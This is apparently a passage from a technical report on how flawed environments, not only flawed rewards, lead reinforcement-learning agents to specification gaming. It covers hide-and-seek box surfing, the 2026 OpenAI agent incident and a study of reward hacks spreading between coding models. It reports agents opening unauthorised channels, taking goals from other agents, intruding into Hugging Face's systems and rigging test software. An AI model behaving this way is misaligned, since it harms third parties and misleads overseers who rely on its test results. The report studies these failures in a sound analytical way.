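Some researchers use endings to make an agent respect limits. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) develops a gradual version of this. Each action gets a continuation probability α between 0 and 1, which is lower the more the action violates a limit. The learning algorithm multiplies both the action's reward and the discount on all later rewards by α. The simulation can keep running, with the ending present only in the sum of rewards, as it is for White's taxi.

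For example, an agent that earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.9 has a value of 10. A single violation with an α of 0.5 halves the current reward and all later rewards, reducing the value to 5. If the agent instead lost 1 point per step, the same violation would raise its value from −10 to −5, giving it a reason to break the limit. The theory therefore assumes that rewards are never negative. Milosevic and colleagues added a positive constant to every reward when they applied the method to a benchmark where rewards can be negative.

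They also prove, more generally, that adding a constant κ to the reward raises the objective (rescaled by 1 − γ) by κ times the probability of surviving to a randomly chosen step, where nearer steps are more likely to be chosen. If every policy always survives, the constant adds the same amount to each policy's objective and doesn't change their ranking. Otherwise, it gives the agent an incentive to survive, and so to stay within the limits.

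Their main application is walking in simulated human bodies with up to 90 muscles. The reward is 1 minus the effort the body uses, with no term for walking. The designers put the instruction to walk in the rule for continuing, where the target speed is one of the limits that determine α, along with limits on footfall force, joint torque and muscle use. Milosevic and colleagues note that without these limits, the best policy would be some trivial behaviour other than walking.

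The trained bodies walked, and in three runs for each of three models, their best gaits matched human data about as well as those from an established method that adjusts the reward during training. The largest model reached its best match after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the established method. But Milosevic and colleagues had to calibrate the limits for each body beforehand.

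The method is better suited to limits that apply at every moment, such as a speed limit, than to limits on a total, such as a fuel budget. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a policy's probability of survival can stay the same while its total cost grows without bound. Across eight safety tasks with budgets, their method greatly reduced violations overall. But in a task where a car has to press buttons, one version of the method either exceeded the budget or earned very little reward when tested with several fixed settings. A low continuation probability also only discourages an action, whereas a mask removes it. For applications that need a guarantee, Milosevic and colleagues recommend adding a method that intervenes directly on unsafe actions, or using one instead.

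## What changes when several agents share one environment?

The environments described so far had rules that stayed the same throughout training. When a second agent learns in the same environment, the result of the first agent's action can depend on what the second has learned to do.

Suppose a second robot works in the warehouse, and the partition now has a gate. At the start of each run, the second robot takes one of ten jobs, and one of those jobs keeps the gate open until the run ends. The first robot has the same reward as before, +10 for a delivery and −1 per step, and it has to set off before it can see the gate. If it heads for the gate and finds it open, it delivers in 2 steps, for a return of 8. If the gate is shut, it turns back and takes the long way round, which makes 14 steps in all and a return of −4. If the second robot takes the gate job with probability p, heading for the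 gate returns on average

8p − 4(1 − p) = 12p − 4.

Going round without trying the gate returns −2, so the gate is worth trying only if p is above 1/6.

An untrained second robot picks its jobs at random, so it takes the gate job with probability p = 0.1, and heading for the gate returns −2.8. The first robot therefore learns to go round. Later, the second robot learns that the gate job gives it the most reward and takes it 90% of the time. Although nobody has edited a reward function or the simulator, heading for the gate now returns 6.8, and the first robot starts driving through the area behind the partition, where people work.

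### The other agents as part of the transition rules

The same calculation works for any number of agents. Let T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the joint rule, which gives the probability of the next state s′ when agent i takes action aᵢ and the others take the combination of actions a₋ᵢ. Let π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) be the probability that the others choose that combination in state s. The transition rule that agent i effectively faces is the joint rule averaged over what the others do:

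Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the combinations a₋ᵢ. In the warehouse, the sum has ten terms, one for each job. Only one of them lets the first robot through the gate, and its weight is p.

If the other agents have fixed policies that depend only on the current state, agent i faces an ordinary MDP with transition rule Tᵢ, and everything in the earlier sections applies. If the other agents are learning, Tᵢ changes with their policies even though the joint rule T stays fixed. A designer's model of the effects of one agent's actions can then be accurate at the start of training and wrong by the end.

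The environment always permitted the route through the gate, because the joint rule allowed it. But designers mostly find out what an environment permits by watching trained agents, and training brings out only behaviour that earns reward. A designer who checked the first robot while its partner was still untrained would have seen it go round the partition, and might have concluded that the gate was harmless. Inspecting the joint rule directly would avoid this problem, but the number of joint actions soon becomes too large to inspect.

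### Hide-and-seek

The best-documented case of this kind is an OpenAI experiment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of one to three simulated agents each to play hide-and-seek. The play area contained randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. An agent could push itself in any direction, turn, grab a nearby object, and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

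At each step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Instead of a wall, there was a penalty of −10 for any agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. The reward had no term for boxes or ramps. An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 40% (96 steps), the seekers couldn't move and nobody received any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. A team could therefore gain or lose at most 144 points from hiding or seeking, before discounting.

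The agents went through six stages:

| Stage | Episodes so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
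| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| Surf defence | Later | Hiders lock the boxes as well before building |

(Baker and colleagues report the third and fourth stages as 75 million and then 10 million episodes after the one before. In a comparison of training set-ups, they put the fourth stage at 132 million.)

Each stage changed the effects of the other team's actions. Ramps were useless to the seekers until the hiders built forts, which a seeker could enter by jumping from a ramp. Once the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away, a seeker could no longer move a ramp by grabbing it. Baker and colleagues call such a sequence an autocurriculum, because competing agents keep setting each other new tasks that no designer wrote.

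The researchers originally believed that ramp defence would be the last stage. They had some reason to, because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. Box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes later, although the simulator's rules had allowed it from the start. Inspecting the agents after 110 million or 300 million episodes would have revealed seekers stuck outside the fort and no sign of surfing.

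Part of that delay may come from the difficulty of surfing itself, which takes a precise sequence of actions. A lone agent might also need a very long time to stumble on it, as with the NetHack trick that earlier methods missed. To separate this explanation from the hiders' influence, one could freeze the hiders at the ramp-defence stage and see how quickly new seekers learn to surf, but Baker and colleagues don't report such a test. Still, a seeker gains nothing by surfing if it can walk up to the hiders or drag a ramp to their fort, so the hiders' learning at least gave the seekers a reason to surf.

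The rewards were a poor guide to how the agents' behaviour was changing. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a flat reward curve can mean that nothing is changing or that both teams are improving equally fast. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had discovered the defence against surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. In these measurements, surfing appeared only as a slight increase in box movement, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

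The number of stages also depended on the layout of the play area. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one agent. Without walls, agents reached four stages when team sizes ranged from one to three, and two stages when each team had one agent, with hiders running away and using boxes as movable shields. The reward was the same in every case. A designer who tested it only without walls would not have seen surfing.

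### Was box surfing a fault?

Two rules together made surfing possible. The movement action applied a force to the agent whether or not it was on the ground, and the grab action attached the agent to an object, including a box underneath it. An agent could therefore stand on a box, grab it and move, taking the box along.

Nobody can do this in the physical world, because a person standing on a box moves forward by pushing the box backward, and if they are also holding on to the box, the two forces cancel. The simulator applied the forward force without the backward one. The rules for moving and for holding cause little trouble separately, since an agent that only moves walks off the box and one that only holds on stays where it is.

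Baker and colleagues list surfing as the fifth of six emergent strategies in their results, but their discussion also gives it as an example of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", along with hiders leaving the play area behind a shield of boxes. They call such behaviour unwanted and say that preventing it is an important direction for research. OpenAI's blog post about the experiment says some of the strategies were ones "we did not know our environment supported".

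The environment was misspecified by the definition in the first section. Expecting ramp defence to be the last stage means assuming, more or less, that seekers cannot get into a fort once the ramps are locked. Under that assumption, riding a box would score no better than waiting outside, but it scored better in the actual simulator.

It is harder to say whether surfing was also specification gaming, because that depends on what the designers intended. They wanted to see how much complexity a simple game could produce, not to build a good seeker, and a seeker on a box really does find the hiders. Someone who wanted to use the seekers' skills on a real robot would see it differently, since the robot would stay put. Two of the six stages in the main result, surfing and the defence against it, exist only because the simulator left out a force, so they are weak evidence about what simple rules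 would produce with accurate physics.

Another experiment by Baker and colleagues shows a different kind of gap. In this game, seekers earned 3 points for each of 50 food pellets they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. The hiders had 100 steps to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

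The preparation phase took away the seekers' actions but didn't fix them in place, so under the effective transition rule, a frozen seeker's position still depended on what the hiders did. While the hiders were untrained, a frozen seeker stayed roughly where it started, so freezing would have appeared to work as intended during the first few thousand episodes.

To keep the hiders near the food, Baker and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for going close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. When they removed the penalty, the hiders took half as long to learn to trap the seekers, and one hider stayed inside the trap. When they applied it from the start of the episode, the hiders took twice as long to learn, but they still trapped the seekers by staying near the middle and using a long box to push them into the corner.

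### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The designers of hide-and-seek knew that the agents would affect each other but were surprised by how. OpenAI had a bigger surprise in 2026, when agents that were supposed to have no contact turned out to share an environment.

OpenAI trains and tests its language-model agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that run the commands the model writes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of these environments are meant to keep agents separate. Some give agents a tool for delegating work to each other, but OpenAI had not enabled communication in many of the environments involved here. But the agents shared access to an internal service that supplied software packages and could also store messages. During training in May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking for it. Other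 agents found such notes and began to add their own.

OpenAI had assumed that its environment specified many separate MDPs with one agent in each. Because the agents shared a service, it actually specified something closer to a Markov game, in which what one agent could read depended on what others had written. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents built the first message board using credentials they had been given for installing packages, without exploiting a vulnerability. As with the StarCraft units that ran out of the controlled area, the mismatch between the assumed and actual environments came from combining parts that each worked roughly as intended.

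In July, the agents used a similar board during a cybersecurity evaluation, and their activity there grew into an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), states that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within about five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

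These counts are approximate because a small part of the communication is missing from the data and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The 1,200 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation.

Some behaviour is possible but worthless until other agents take it up, such as using a message board. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting something that helps with a given task, an agent that checks the board has a 0.1% chance of finding help when one other agent uses it, and about a 70% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) when 1,200 others do. These numbers are invented, and real agents don't post independently, but the example shows why a test with a handful of agents could make such a channel look harmless.

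In a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, OpenAI found that unauthorised communication stayed about as common overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The company believes the habit began as a generalisation from tasks where agents were supposed to collaborate, and that training then reinforced it. In July, the agents' weights were no longer changing, but the board filled up over hours and days, so what an agent could expect to find there kept changing.

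### What else caused the incident?

The tasks partly explain why agents wanted to use a shared service that could hold messages. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

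METR reports that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that could not be done. The benchmark's developers had included these impossible tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a software flaw is exploitable. OpenAI describes such situations as difficult tasks "without a safe exit". The warehouse robot had the same problem when pallets blocked its route.

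OpenAI also names causes that have little to do with the environment. It lists four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the board. In one case, an agent recognised that an action would harm a real company's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to.

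OpenAI's own precautions were also incomplete. The monitoring it uses elsewhere did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not learn of its significance.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. The rate can drop by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. The experiments are preliminary, and they change the prompt and the software together. The prompt is an instruction, but the software also affects what the model can do, so it is partly environment. Still, a difference that large is hard to explain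 if the shared service alone caused the incident. Some agents also read the board, recognised what was happening and declined to take part.

This case only partly fits the usual account of specification gaming, in which an agent finds the behaviour that scores best. The agents had worked out early on how to produce the answers their tasks asked for, but they held back because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed, and the attack did not improve their scores. The designers were also mistaken about the environment, because they had overlooked a channel in it.

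Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people see the incident. METR's investigators did not read the company's report before publishing theirs or try to confirm its claims, so the 93% figure comes only from OpenAI's analysis. However, METR's finding about impossible tasks is consistent with OpenAI's evidence.

### Shortcuts that spread from one agent to another

The incident happened once, in complicated circumstances, and nobody can rerun it without the message board. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), published a few weeks later, reports more controlled evidence that contact with other agents changes how an agent uses a flaw in its environment. In the experiment, language models received programming tasks whose automatic tests had a known weakness. The submitted code could interfere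 with the testing software and so pass without solving the task.

Hu and colleagues first trained small open-weight models to write code, rewarding them for passing weak tests, until the models often exploited the weakness. These models were the sources, and the targets were 14 other models that the researchers did not train. They counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter version of them.

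In one set-up, a planner model wrote instructions and a target model turned them into code. The tests, and a weakness in them, were the same whichever model was the planner. With an ordinary model as planner, no target produced confirmed hacks on more than 1% of problems, so someone who evaluated the targets this way would reasonably have concluded that the weakness didn't matter. With a source model as planner, every target produced some hacks, and one did so on 41% of problems.

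In other set-ups, the targets saw programs that a source had written for other tasks. The results for one of the sources, with ten example programs where the targets saw code, vary a great deal between targets:

| Target | Hacks after seeing the source's code | Hacks after a failed first attempt | Hacks when following the source's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% | 19% |
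| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 41% |

The columns aren't directly comparable. The first is a share of all submitted programs. The second covers only cases where the target had seen the source's code, failed the tests and received an error report. The third counts problems on which any attempt contained a hack while the planner kept revising its plan. But a model that rarely or never used the trick in one test could still use it in another. GPT-5.5 almost never copied it at first, yet used it in a quarter of the cases where its first attempt had failed. Llama 3.3 never copied it from code but often followed a plan that contained it.

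A low figure doesn't always indicate restraint, because a target may fail to understand or implement the trick. The figure also depends on which trick the source uses. With a second source that used a different trick, the first-column figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 19% instead of 85%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the first source's trick looked like ordinary, reusable testing code, while the second's seemed unrelated to the task.

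They also tested whether the trick would survive without the source. In these chains, each new coder saw passing programs from the coder before it, and only the first coder saw any from the source. Suppose that a small share x of the passing programs are hacks. A coder that sees k of them has a probability of about kx of seeing one hack, and then hacks with probability θ₁. A coder that sees no hacks passes honestly with probability u₀. Among the next round's passing programs, the share of hacks is therefore about

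(kθ₁ / u₀) × x.

Hu and colleagues call kθ₁/u₀ the propagation factor. Hacks spread if it is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, like infections in an epidemic. For example, if coders see five programs (k = 5) and have a 10% chance of copying a hack (θ₁ = 0.1), the factor is about 0.6 when they solve 80% of tasks honestly (u₀ = 0.8) and 2.5 when they solve only 20%. The formula holds only while hacks are rare, and it assumes that coders see a random sample of programs and never hack without having seen an example.

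The experiments broadly agree with the formula. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On tasks that a coder could solve unaided at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains after the source had gone. In one series of chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro, hacks became more common, and comments justifying them became more frequent and more persuasive. The formula may also help explain the OpenAI incident, where the discussion centred on tasks that no model had solved. If agents can't pass honestly, u₀ is close to zero and even a small tendency to copy is enough for a shortcut to spread. This is only an analogy, since those agents exchanged ideas and tools as well as finished solutions.

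Hacks can spread further if a model decides which coder does each task. Hu and colleagues had several models assign each task to one of four coders, based partly on how often each coder's earlier programs had passed. Several of them chose the coder that was the source of the hacks more often than they chose an untrained copy of the same model, which gives the source more chances to influence the other coders.

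In another test, one model combined the work of a source and three ordinary coders into a final program. The final program almost never contained a hack if an ordinary coder's program had also passed the tests, but some models kept the hack if only the source's program had passed.

All targets hacked less when they had to review their own code before submitting it, although most still hacked sometimes. A separate reviewing model could cut accepted hacks to zero or nearly zero, but the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

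These results don't show how often such shortcuts arise. Hu and colleagues trained their sources on synthetic documents about the testing software before the coding training. Sources that had only the documents, or only the coding training, passed on almost nothing through their code.

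## Why do analyses of the reward function miss flaws in the environment?

Suppose the warehouse designer asks a colleague to check her task before training starts. The colleague reads the reward function, which gives +10 for a delivery and −1 for every step, and concludes that the robot should drive quickly round the partition. Both picture a solid partition, so neither finds a mistake, and the robot learns to drive straight through it.

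Like this check, much of the research on specification gaming examines the reward closely and takes the rest of the task as given. This is understandable, because the standard definitions need a fixed environment in which to compare reward functions, and designers write a reward for the situations they have in mind. Also, once someone has found a flaw in an environment, they can often describe it as a missing penalty in the reward.

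### Definitions that need a fixed environment

The first section gave the inequality that *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* uses to compare a written reward with the true one. In full, two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies and an environment

(S, A, T, I, _, γ),

where S is the set of states, A the action set, T the transition rules, I the starting distribution and γ the discount factor. The blank is the place for the reward function, and it is the only entry that differs between the two sides of the comparison.

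Suppose people work behind the warehouse partition, so the designer's true reward is the written one minus 100 if the robot crosses it:

| Behaviour | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drive round the partition | −2 | −2 |
| Drive through the partition, if it is soft | 8 | −92 |

If the partition is solid, no policy crosses it, so the two reward functions agree on every policy and are unhackable. If the partition is soft, the written reward scores driving through it 10 points higher than driving round it, while the true reward scores driving through 90 points lower, so the same two functions are hackable. Applying the definition with the actual transition rules therefore reveals flaws in the environment. But a designer would apply it with the rules she believes in, and would conclude that her reward is unhackable.

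The notation makes flaws in the environment easy to overlook. The paper fixes the environment, averages each reward over the possible next states, and works only with that average. The average includes the transition probabilities, such as β in the recycling robot's 4β − 3.

The paper's main theorem applies more widely because it holds under any transition rules. It also covers policies that choose at random, and it is much stricter than the house-cleaning example suggested. In that example, a reward that ignored the kitchen never reversed the owner's ranking, as long as the robot followed a fixed list of rooms. That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the whole house with probability 0.4, and otherwise doing nothing, scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 under the written reward and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 under the owner's, so the two rewards rank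 these two policies in opposite orders.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that this always happens over the set of all policies, unless the two reward functions rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. So a designer can know that an incomplete reward is risky without knowing the environment, because the reward will be hackable in any environment where the missing part changes the ranking, unless it gives every policy the same value there. The theorem doesn't show whether the environment with the partition is one of these. The paper also calls its definition "arguably too strict", since it counts behaviour that no training run would find, and hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking. If the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, some rewards will always rank them differently from the true reward without being hackable.

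*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The written reward must correlate with the true one over the base policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. If the warehouse's base policy is to drive round the partition, the correlation is perfect, because the two rewards agree at every step of that route. Driving through earns −92 instead of −2, so the written reward is hackable, but, as before, working this out requires knowing that the partition is soft.

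### Nine reward functions in four simulators

Most experiments on reward misspecification have the same design. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used four existing environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated epidemic based on data from Austin, Texas, a simulated diabetes patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these environments, trained agents on them, and measured how the true reward changed as they used larger neural networks for the agents.

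| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
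| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the case of speed and commuting time, the agent controls cars that join a motorway from a ramp. Small neural networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp permanently, which raised the average speed by keeping motorway traffic fast, but left the people in the stopped cars stuck.

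The result depends on the traffic as well as the reward. Suppose, with invented speeds, that there are ten cars and one is on the ramp. If that car merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 and the average is 22.5, so stopping scores better. With three cars on the ramp, stopping them all would lower the average to 17.5, so merging would score better. Average speed may therefore be an adequate reward on some roads but a bad one on others. Pan and colleagues show that a reward can fail in a plausible environment, but their design doesn't separate how much of the failure comes from the reward and how much from the environment.

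Pan and colleagues came across a flaw in an environment while studying misspecified rewards. In Riverraid, they rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. Pan and colleagues describe the bug, but their three categories of misspecification cover only errors in the reward: wrong weights, the wrong quantity, or too narrow an area or period of measurement. The table lists this reward as harmless because larger networks generally flew better and scored more points.

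Pan and colleagues also ran two experiments that changed the environment but kept the written reward, although they present them as tests of more capable agents. In the traffic simulator, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then made the step smaller. This finer control left the written reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information. The written reward again stayed about the same, while the true reward fell slightly. They define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, so a larger action set counts as more power. By this report's definitions, the first experiment shows that the same written reward can produce worse behaviour when the action set changes.

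### Rewards written for what the designer pictured

In the first section's lava example, the written reward was evidence of what the designer wanted, but only for the environment she had pictured. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this idea in inverse reward design, a method that infers the true reward from that evidence.

The inference uses Bayes' rule. The robot considers many possible true rewards. For each one, it asks how likely the designer would have been to write the reward she did. The model for this is

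probability of the written reward ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's imagined environment, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot then combines these probabilities with its prior beliefs about what people tend to want.

If the imagined environment has no lava, V is the same whether a lava cell is worth −10 or +10. The robot therefore becomes fairly sure about the worth of grass and dirt but remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

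The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Suppose a short route crosses one lava cell, a detour loses 4 extra points, and the robot considers lava values of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward drives across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst candidate reward, here −10, so it takes the detour.

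They tested this on simulated maps. Apart from the target, the designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector, only a list of 50 numbers describing how each cell looked. The method worked less well when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

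The method recovers a range of rewards the designer might have intended, not the single true one. It assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer pictured, that she wrote a sensible reward for that environment, and that the candidate rewards include something close to the true one. In the experiments, every candidate was a weighted sum of features. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure.

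A missing transition rule may not look unfamiliar to the robot the way lava does. Suppose the warehouse robot describes each route by two features, the number of deliveries and the number of steps. Driving through the partition makes one delivery in 2 steps, which beats the 12-step route under every candidate reward function that rewards deliveries and penalizes steps, so even the most cautious robot would drive through. If "crossed the partition" were a third feature, the robot would be as unsure about it as it is about lava, and would take the longer route. The designer wouldn't have to decide how bad crossing is, but someone would have to include the feature, or the robot's raw observations would have to differ when it crosses.

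### When a penalty can replace a missing rule

The warehouse designer could also have subtracted points for crossing the partition, and the shortcut would then have looked like a flaw in her reward function. We can use simple arithmetic to work out when such a penalty is effective.

Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a penalty C is subtracted whenever a forbidden transition occurs. Before the penalty, returns range from 0 to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. An action that is certain to cause the forbidden transition therefore returns at most 10 − C, while a policy that never leads to it returns at least 0. If such a policy is available, any penalty above 10 makes it better than taking the action.

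If the action causes the forbidden transition only with probability p, its return is at most 10 − pC, and the penalty has to exceed

10 / p.

If the forbidden transition has a probability of 0.01, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. A delay also raises the required penalty, because the agent discounts later penalties. If the transition is certain but comes 10 steps after the action, the penalty has to exceed 10 / 0.9¹⁰, or about 29.

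These penalties are always large enough, though a smaller one may also work. In the undiscounted warehouse, driving through returns 8 − C and driving round returns −2, so a penalty C just above 10 is enough. In hide-and-seek, the −10 penalty for leaving the play area similarly took the place of a wall.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves a similar result for an agent that can never leave an unsafe state and receives a penalty at every step there. The proof assumes that any unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within a known number of steps, and that after a safe action the agent can stay safe indefinitely.

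The formulas contain p and the length of the delay, which are facts about the transition rules, so a designer who doesn't know them can only guess at the penalty. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent estimates the penalty as it learns and applies the current estimate whenever it reaches an unsafe state, but the designer still has to tell it which states are unsafe. One of the tests was a gridworld with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time.

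### What a penalty can't do

The designer has to know about the forbidden transition before she can penalise it. She didn't know that the partition was soft. If she had, she could have added a penalty, bolted a board to the partition, or done both. "The reward should have included a penalty" correctly describes the fault, but only someone who has already found the shortcut can use that description.

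The reward function also has to detect the transition. Suppose it receives only the number of steps and whether the parcel arrived. A robot that drives through the partition and then waits 10 steps before delivering produces the same inputs as one that takes the 12-step route, so no formula based on those inputs can penalise only the first. Penalising suspiciously fast deliveries would only teach the robot to wait. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering with the reward itself, as long as the state captures the effects of the tampering. Meeting that condition may require installing a new sensor, which changes more than the reward function.

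A penalty works differently if every action carries some risk. Suppose that moving earns 1 point per step and has a 2% chance of causing an accident, while standing still earns nothing and has a 1% chance. Moving is better for any penalty below 100, because the extra point is then worth more than the extra 1% of the penalty. Above 100, the robot never moves, so a "large enough" penalty stops the work without removing the risk. The designer has to weigh accidents against work, and the same penalty can produce different behaviour when the floor changes. If moving on another floor has a 5% chance of causing an accident, the robot stops working at any penalty above 25.

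### One penalty for every bad state

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* gives an example in which raising the penalty for bad states makes the intended action look worse. A robot can take one of two routes to a goal. The first always puts it in a bad state for one step, such as bumping into a table, before it reaches the goal. The second takes it cleanly to the goal with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves it in another bad state forever. The designer wants the highest chance of reaching the goal without ever being in a bad state. That chance is 0 on the first route and 1 − p on the second, so the robot should always take the second.

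The discount factor is 0.8, reaching the goal earns 1, and every step in a bad state costs r. Being stuck forever costs r(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5r. Counting from the first step after the choice, the first route is worth 0.8 − r and the second is worth

0.8(1 − p) − 5pr.

| Cost of a bad step, r | First route | Second route, p = 0.1 | Second route, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
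| 1 | −0.20 | 0.22 | −0.94 |
| 10 | −9.20 | −4.28 | −14.44 |

If the chance of slipping, p, is 10%, the second route is better whenever the penalty r is above 0.16. Once p reaches 20%, no positive r makes the second route better. The first route involves exactly one bad step, while the second involves 5p on average after discounting. When p is 30%, that average is 1.5, so raising the penalty hurts the second route more than the first.

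The paper's conclusion that no reward function creates the right incentive in this case is too strong. The paper concedes in a footnote that a negative r below −0.48 would work, although this means rewarding the robot for bumping into things. The designer could also penalise the table but not the place where the robot gets stuck, or penalise entering a bad state but not staying there. The example shows only that no single penalty per step in a bad state works for every p. Penalising entry has a related weakness, because the penalty needed grows without limit as p approaches 1.

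The paper's own solution is to state the task in a version of temporal logic, a formal language for describing what should happen over time. The task becomes "avoid bad states until you reach the goal", and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying that statement. Software turns the statement into a small MDP that records whether the robot has been in a bad state yet, and combines it with the environment. The robot earns 1 for reaching the goal with a clean record and nothing otherwise, so the second route is better for every p below 1. (The paper names the first action at this point, but its own success probabilities show that it means the second.)

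Ordinary temporal logic has a drawback for learning agents. If a robot has a 0.001 chance of leaving a good state at each step, its chance of staying there forever is 0, but if it has no chance of leaving, its chance of staying is 1. No finite amount of experience can separate the two cases with certainty. The paper therefore gives each requirement a random time limit. With a limit that averages 10 steps, the chance of staying in the good state is about 99% in the first case and 100% in the second, so a small error in estimating the chance of leaving matters little.

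But the best behaviour still depends on the dynamics, and now also on the time limit. Suppose a safe route takes 12 steps, a 2-step route has a 5% chance of touching something bad, and the requirement has a 1% chance of expiring at each step. The safe route succeeds with probability 0.99¹², or about 89%, and the short route succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.99², or about 93%, so the robot takes the short route. If the chance of expiring at each step is 0.1% instead, it takes the safe route.

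Someone also has to label the bad states in each environment. "Deliver the parcel without entering a bad state" doesn't stop the warehouse robot from driving through the partition unless the area behind it carries the label. The paper's method doesn't supply rules that the designer never thought of. It lets the designer state the task without building probabilities into a penalty, but it requires a longer description of the state. In one of the paper's examples, a grid of 25 states grows to 98 once the software adds the record-keeping.

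### Comparing rewards with and without the dynamics

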